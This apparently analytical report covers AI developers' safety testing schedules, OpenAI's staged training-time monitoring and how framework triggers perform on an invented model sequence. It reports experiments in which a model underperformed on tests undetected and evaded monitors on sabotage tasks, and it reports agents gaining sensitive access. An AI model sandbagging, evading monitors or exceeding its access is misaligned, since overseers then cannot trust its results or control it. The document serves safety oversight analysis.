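OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training. It had previously focused on the uses and training runs it considered most dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company left one model unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring rules and testing schedules based on expected capability can both fail when a developer underestimates a model.

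The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Since 7 August, it has covered all tool use by Astra. Monitoring works in stages:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find a possible problem, they pass it to automated investigators that use more compute. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
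3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages its safety, security and research teams.
4. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that this is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Staff could therefore take up to an hour to stop a serious problem after the system flags it. That may be too slow for a fast-working model, but it is much faster than a full assessment, which can take a month or so.

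OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. It usually adds a smaller percentage to the compute for a whole training run, because reinforcement learning also uses compute to update the model's weights. If producing output takes 70% of a run's compute and OpenAI monitors all of that output, monitoring adds about 14% to the run's compute.

The figure also varies a good deal between workloads, perhaps because the first-stage detectors escalate more sessions in some than in others. Suppose these detectors use 5% as much compute as the workload they monitor, and an investigation uses three times as much as the session it examines. If the detectors escalate 5% of sessions, investigations add 15%, for a total of 20%. If they escalate only 1%, the total is 8%. Training that involves a lot of cybersecurity work may be among the most compute-intensive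 to monitor, because ordinary activity there looks suspicious.

Monitoring is useful between full assessments because it records what a model does throughout the run. A test every few weeks can easily miss bad behavior that appears for only a few days. But monitoring shows a model's abilities only when the model uses them. During months of programming tasks, a model may never show that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers have to ask it directly before deciding how strong the safeguards should be, because monitoring doesn't show how much damage the model could do if those safeguards failed.

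The monitors also need regular testing. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial experiments, where the company pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes evade the monitors on sabotage tasks. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions.

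The result matters for testing schedules because monitoring is one way to catch a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. If a new model gets better at both underperforming and evading monitors, tests and monitors together give less protection than you would expect from their separate success rates. A large gain in capability is therefore a reason to retest the monitors before relying on them.

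### Turning August's decisions into rules

In August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to include these safeguards. A month after restarting the large run, it published early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argued that developers should prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

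The guidelines fill some of the gaps left in August. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a process in which someone writes a dissenting report on the safety case and the training team must answer it. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and OpenAI must have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the safety case.

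Giving each reviewer a veto is a stronger check than a single decision by the leadership, but all the reviewers work for OpenAI. The three main parts of the safety case are alignment training, containment and monitoring. They don't include a fresh capability assessment, which is a significant omission for a much larger run because safeguards strong enough for the current model may be too weak for the next.

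OpenAI soon announced another pause, this time in training its latest models, after more reports of agents gaining sensitive access and behaving unexpectedly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that the announcement came at about the time OpenAI published the guidelines. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described tighter containment and the resumption of frontier training. The main change was that OpenAI said it was cutting off internet access for this training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). It isn't clear whether the second pause interrupted the run that had restarted in August.

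OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework by the end of November. Its *Safety* page listed none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and later posts described safeguards and proposals but didn't replace the 2025 framework.

One of those proposals could eventually give the industry a common way to measure the size of a step. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's plan to base shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If L is the model's average prediction error per token, in natural-logarithm units, its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

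Perplexity, like the prediction error that Anthropic once planned to track, is a poor measure of gains from post-training. The run OpenAI put on hold in August was a reinforcement-learning run, so a limit based only on perplexity might not have applied to it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, called for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems premature for a first proposal, but until OpenAI specifies the threshold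 and the evidence, nobody could show that a developer had broken the rule.

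## The schedules applied to one uneven sequence of models

Each company has tested its own models and kept most of its compute figures private, so real releases don't show which testing schedule works best. For a fairer comparison, this section applies the schedules to an invented sequence of models, with compute steps similar in size to those real models have taken.

A developer has just fully assessed its baseline model, which was too weak to pass any of the warning tests. The developer then starts a 90-day training run at constant speed, which ends with 30 times the baseline model's effective compute. Ten monthly updates follow, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. That is about 23-fold growth a year, somewhat less than Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold a year for 2018 to 2024. The safety buffer is sixfold and accurate, a full assessment takes 30 days, and every model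 is harmless. The developer also assesses the finished model on day 90, whichever rule it follows.

### Tests during the 90-day run

The run adds a third of the baseline model's effective compute each day, so the new model matches the baseline's effective compute on day 3 and reaches twice that amount on day 6.

| Trigger | Interim tests, with effective compute relative to the baseline | Gap before the final test |
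|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Day 6 (2×), day 12 (4×), day 24 (8×), day 48 (16×) | 42 days |
| 4-fold | Day 12 (4×), day 48 (16×) | 42 days |
| 6-fold | Day 18 (6×) | 72 days |

The tests cluster early in the run because the triggers are set at multiples of compute, while the run adds the same amount of compute every day. Going from 2× to 4× takes six days, and going from 8× to 16× takes 24. The next doubling would fall on day 96, after the run has ended. Under the 2-fold trigger, testers have to start three assessments in the first 24 days and only one in the following 65. If each assessment takes 30 days, three overlap from day 24 to day 36.

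Effective compute grows only 1.9-fold in the long gap at the end, between day 48 and day 90, so the gap is less alarming than its length suggests. But the developer does nearly half of the run's training in that time, on the most capable version of the model. Post-training is also likely to happen then, and a measure based on pretraining can miss those gains. If reinforcement learning adds an unmeasured threefold gain near the end, real growth since day 48 is 5.6-fold, almost the whole buffer. Under the 6-fold trigger, real growth since day 18 is 15-fold.

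### When the results are due

Each test result covers models with up to six times the effective compute of the model tested. The run reaches the limit of the baseline model's assessment on day 18. Under the 4-fold trigger, testers start the next test on day 12, so they have 6 days to produce a result. That result, for a checkpoint at 4× the baseline's effective compute, covers models up to 24×, which the run reaches on day 72. Testers start the following test on day 48, so they have 24 days to finish it.

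The 2-fold trigger leaves 12 days for the test that starts on day 6, then 24 and 48 days for the next two. The deadline for its last interim test falls after the run ends. The 6-fold trigger leaves no time, because the model reaches the edge of the buffer on the day the test starts, so training has to stop until the result arrives. With no interim test, the finished model is at 30×, which is 5 times the 6× that the last result covered.

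The first deadline is always the tightest. If the run lasts D days and ends at R times the baseline, a trigger set at M with a buffer of B allows

D × (B − M) / R days

for the first test. Neither of the smaller triggers allows the 30 days that a full assessment takes, and making the trigger smaller still wouldn't help. Even if testers started on day 3, with a checkpoint no better than the baseline model, they would have only 15 days. For a 4-fold trigger to allow 30 days, the developer would have to stretch the run to 450 days.

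The realistic alternative is to pause training whenever the model reaches the edge of the buffer before a result arrives. Under the 4-fold trigger, training would stop for 30 days in total, 24 during the first assessment and 6 during the second. Under the 6-fold trigger, it would also stop for 30 days, but all in one pause and with one fewer assessment. The 2-fold trigger would cut the delay to 18 days but require four interim assessments, some of them running at the same time.

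A small trigger is more useful when testing is quick. If an assessment took five days, a developer with a 4-fold trigger would never have to stop training, while one with a 6-fold trigger still would.

### Ten small updates and the choice of baseline

Together, the ten updates raise effective compute 13.8-fold, although no single update is large. If the developer measures growth from the last model that had a full assessment, each trigger eventually fires.

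| Update | Growth since the large model | Trigger reached |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 2.2-fold | 2-fold |
| Sixth | 4.8-fold | 4-fold |
| Seventh | 6.3-fold | 6-fold |

The 2-fold trigger fires again at the sixth and ninth updates because each assessment resets the baseline. If the developer instead measures growth from the previous release, it finds a 1.3-fold increase each time, and no trigger fires. By the tenth update, the model is 2.3 times beyond the buffer, even though the developer has followed its rule.

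Even with the right baseline, the 6-fold trigger fires too late. The sixth update is at 4.8-fold and the seventh at 6.3-fold, so the model is already past the 6-fold buffer when the trigger fires. To avoid this, the trigger multiplied by the largest expected update has to stay within the buffer. With a 4-fold trigger and a 6-fold buffer, updates can be up to 1.5-fold.

Comparing each update directly with the last fully assessed model keeps small errors from compounding, and it takes no more work than comparing it with the previous update. If staff instead multiply together the increases between successive updates, and slightly underestimate each one as 1.2-fold, their running total passes 4-fold only at the eighth update, when the true figure is 8.2-fold.

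Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026 and described the changes in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta will publish a new preparedness report, which covers its tests, safeguards and reasons for deployment, if a significant update uses substantially more compute than the cumulative total for the last version with a report. This is a good baseline because it counts all the small increases in compute since that report together.

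But Meta doesn't put a number on "substantial", and it counts compute rather than effective compute. If each update got its 1.3-fold gain from only 5% more compute, ten updates would raise the total by 63%. A separate criterion covers changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities, but Meta doesn't specify which earlier version it will compare them with. Meta also presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after a non-material modification, even one that increases relevant capabilities. If staff compared each update with the previous release and judged it non-material, all ten could keep the large model's rating.

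The outcome under Microsoft's fine-tuning rule also depends on what counts as the base model. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires quick tests when fine-tuning uses more than a third of the base model's compute. If an update gets its whole 1.3-fold gain from extra compute, the fine-tuning uses 30% of its predecessor's total, just under the limit. But the first two updates together use 69% of the original large model's compute, well over the limit. Microsoft has other rules that would probably catch these updates.

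### A six-month date and a capability-change trigger

A six-month schedule misses the large run, because the developer assessed the baseline model just before the run started and no new test is due before day 90. The next assessment is due six months after the one on day 90, at the sixth update. The 4-fold trigger happens to fire at the same update, because six monthly 1.3-fold updates compound to 4.8-fold growth.

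The date could fall inside the run if the developer had assessed the baseline model earlier. The chance of this is about even, since the run takes up half of a six-month period. But a single interim test can cover the whole run only if it falls between day 15 and day 18. A checkpoint from before day 15 is too weak for its result to cover the finished model, and after day 18 the model is outside the buffer. A random date has less than a 2% chance of falling in those three days.

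A capability-change trigger can do much better, depending on when staff run the quick checks. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, and with their average value for how capability rises with compute, the large run adds 0.57 points and each update adds 0.04. If the developer orders a full assessment whenever capability has risen 0.2 points since the last one (equivalent to a 3.3-fold increase in effective compute), the fifth and tenth updates will trigger one. A single update adds much too little to do so, and its effect might be hard to distinguish from noise.

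If staff check a checkpoint every week during the run, the trigger fires on day 14, four days before the model leaves the buffer, and again on day 49. If they wait until the run is finished, it fires on day 90 and gives no warning. Weekly checks also depend on checkpoint scores, which may be too low. If the scores understate effective compute by a factor of 1.5, staff don't order the assessment until day 21, three days after the model leaves the buffer.

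The table below compares the rules for a developer that keeps training during each 30-day assessment. The number of assessments includes the one on day 90, and growth during the updates is measured from the last full assessment.

| Rule | Full assessments: run + updates | Furthest beyond the buffer: run | Furthest beyond the buffer: updates | Who exercises judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold trigger | 5 + 3 | 2 times | Stays inside | Staff who measure effective compute |
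| 4-fold trigger | 3 + 1 | 2.3 times | At the edge | Staff who measure effective compute |
| 6-fold trigger | 2 + 1 | 2.7 times | 1.4 times | Staff who measure effective compute |
| Six-month date | 1 + 1 | 5 times | At the edge | Nobody, as far as timing goes |
| Capability change, weekly checks | 3 + 2 | 2.4 times | Stays inside | Staff who decide what is material |
| Capability change, finished models only | 1 + 2 | 5 times | Stays inside | Staff who decide what is material |

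"At the edge" means that the result arrives just as the seventh update takes the model past sixfold. The 2-fold trigger performs best, but it requires eight full assessments in 13 months and still doesn't keep the large run inside the buffer. The rules differ much more in how far the model goes beyond the buffer if nobody tests it during the run.

### What current frameworks would require

None of the seven developers in the next table now sets a multiple of effective compute at which a full assessment is due. Microsoft is the most specific about timing. Its 2026 framework keeps the earlier quick tests at set stages and every six months, and adds one after post-training. Staff then carry out a deeper assessment of any model with frontier capabilities. Microsoft builds the quick tests from benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so scores can still rise after a large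 step in compute.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also calls for tests during training, and again before any major update that could meaningfully improve a model's underlying capabilities. Amazon applies the framework to models smaller than its largest ones too. After an earlier report on the company's Premier model, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) assessed Nova 2.0 Lite, one of Amazon's most capable reasoning models, for help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

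xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has the longest fixed interval. xAI will carry out a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and requires evaluations before a public release. Smaller evaluations "may" follow an updated model, a serious incident or a material change in risk. If the monthly updates continued for a full year after day 90, effective compute would grow 23-fold before the next full assessment was due, almost four times what a sixfold buffer covers.

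| Developer | During the 30-fold run | During the ten updates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No required test | Risk Report with test results at least every six months | Anthropic, which judges what is "significantly" more capable |
| OpenAI | Checkpoint test if its own forecasts justify one | Tests if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain | Safety Advisory Group and leadership |
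| Google DeepMind | No test at a set point | Full assessment after a material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risks | Staff and an internal governance body |
| Meta | More tests if capability indicators rise | New report after a substantial rise in compute or a material gain in capability | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft | Quick tests; deeper ones for frontier capabilities | Quick tests every six months; deeper ones after a material change in risk | Executive officers or their delegates |
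| Amazon | Tests at unspecified points | Tests before major updates | Senior leadership |
| xAI | Checks "as appropriate" | Full assessment within a year; smaller tests optional | xAI's internal governance |

The European Union's code of practice doesn't require a test at any set point in the run either.

In a run like this one, a developer can keep a promise to test "during training" by testing on day 5 or on day 80. A test on day 5 covers models only up to 10×, which the run reaches on day 30. A test on day 80 comes 62 days after the model left the buffer. Microsoft and Amazon could close most of this gap by tying the interim test to effective compute.

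For cybersecurity, Meta uses fixed alarm levels, as OpenAI does, so small updates can't add up unnoticed if it tests each one. Its quick tests are simple hacking puzzles, and a model gets ten tries at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and doesn't deploy it until staff have finished more realistic tests. Allowing ten tries makes the alarm more sensitive. If the tries are independent, a model with a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on a single try has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

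Elsewhere, the timing depends on words like "material" and "major", which the developer's own staff interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found this kind of discretion throughout, often without a clear statement of who had the final say. Several frameworks have changed since then, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited five large developers with fuller versions. It found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

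Numbers also make it easier to notice when a company relaxes its schedule. A reader who compares two versions of a framework can easily spot a change from fourfold to sixfold, but can't spot staff gradually becoming more relaxed about what counts as "material", because the wording stays the same. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, a reader couldn't learn from the company's own account both what had changed and in which direction. That falls to 30% if a vague mention of the type of commitment is enough. The share of weakenings is probably somewhat too high, because Zhu counted changes that were stricter in one respect and looser in another as weakenings. A language model also did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes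 independently.

### Combined rules

The simplest way to combine rules is to test at whichever trigger comes first. Naver's rule does this with a quarterly date and a sixfold trigger, though the passage METR quotes applies it only to the risk of losing control of a model. On the invented sequence, it would require tests on day 18 and day 90, then at the third, sixth and ninth updates. The quarterly date keeps the updates well inside the buffer. But in the large run, the sixfold trigger still leaves no time for the test, and the quarterly date comes only when training is over.

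METR's policy template combines a fourfold trigger with a six-month deadline. Here both fall at the sixth update, so the deadline makes no difference. It would matter if staff underestimated the gains. If they measured each update as a 1.1-fold gain, the total after ten updates would be only 2.6-fold and the fourfold trigger would never fire, but the deadline would still require a test at the sixth update.

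A combination of this kind deals well with small updates and measurement errors, but it doesn't make results arrive any sooner, so the developer also needs a rule about when to stop. Under METR's template, the developer halts frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an assessment that its security matches the model's capabilities. Four weeks is too long for this run. If the assessment starts on day 12, the halt comes on day 40, when the model is 2.2 times beyond the buffer. For the assessment that starts on day 48, the halt comes on day 76, four days late. METR calls many of the template's details illustrative and warns that its measures for frontier models may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. A halt at a set level of effective compute would work better than one after a set number of weeks, because it would come on time however fast the run was.

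METR's template requires a written case, approved by a third party, before further training. That case could also limit the size of the step. If it allowed no more than the sixfold buffer, the developer would have to stop by day 18 and get new results before continuing. Outside approval also takes the final decision away from the people who want the run to go ahead.

A cap delays a run each time training has to stop for an assessment. If an R-fold run is split into steps of at most K-fold, the number of stops is ln R / ln K, rounded up, minus one. For a 30-fold run, a sixfold cap means one stop, a fourfold cap means two, and a twofold cap means four. With 30-day assessments, these caps would delay the run by 30, 60 and 120 days, respectively.

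The developer could instead make the buffer larger before a large run. During a 30-day assessment, this run adds ten times the baseline model's effective compute. If the assessment starts at 4×, the model is at 14× when the result arrives, so a 14-fold buffer would let training continue without a pause. In general, for an assessment that takes t days, the developer needs

B ≥ M + R × t / D.

Skipping interim tests entirely would require a 30-fold buffer. Google DeepMind's option to move its alert thresholds comes closest to this approach.

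A larger buffer means easier warning tests. Anthropic's models already pass most of its quick biology tests, so making those tests easier would only produce more alarms that are weak evidence of real danger. But a larger buffer is an easy way to avoid a pause in areas where current models still fail the tests by a wide margin. A larger buffer also seems unnecessary for small updates. With a 30-fold buffer, a single result would cover twelve of them, and the developer could go a year without noticing that one had gained a new ability.

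The cap seems the better choice for the large run, combined with a rule that updates get a full assessment after fourfold growth since the last one or after six months, whichever comes first. If the developer paused the large run on day 16, when the model is at 5.3×, the result would cover models up to 32×, just enough for the finished one. This plan needs three full assessments over the whole sequence, compared with eight under the 2-fold trigger, and keeps the large run inside the buffer. However, a single pause leaves very little room for error, because the model uses almost the entire buffer both before and after it. With two pauses, on about day 9 and day 29, each step would be 3.1-fold, and the estimates could be off by a factor of 1.9 before the model exceeded the buffer. The second pause would add one more assessment and another 30 days' delay.
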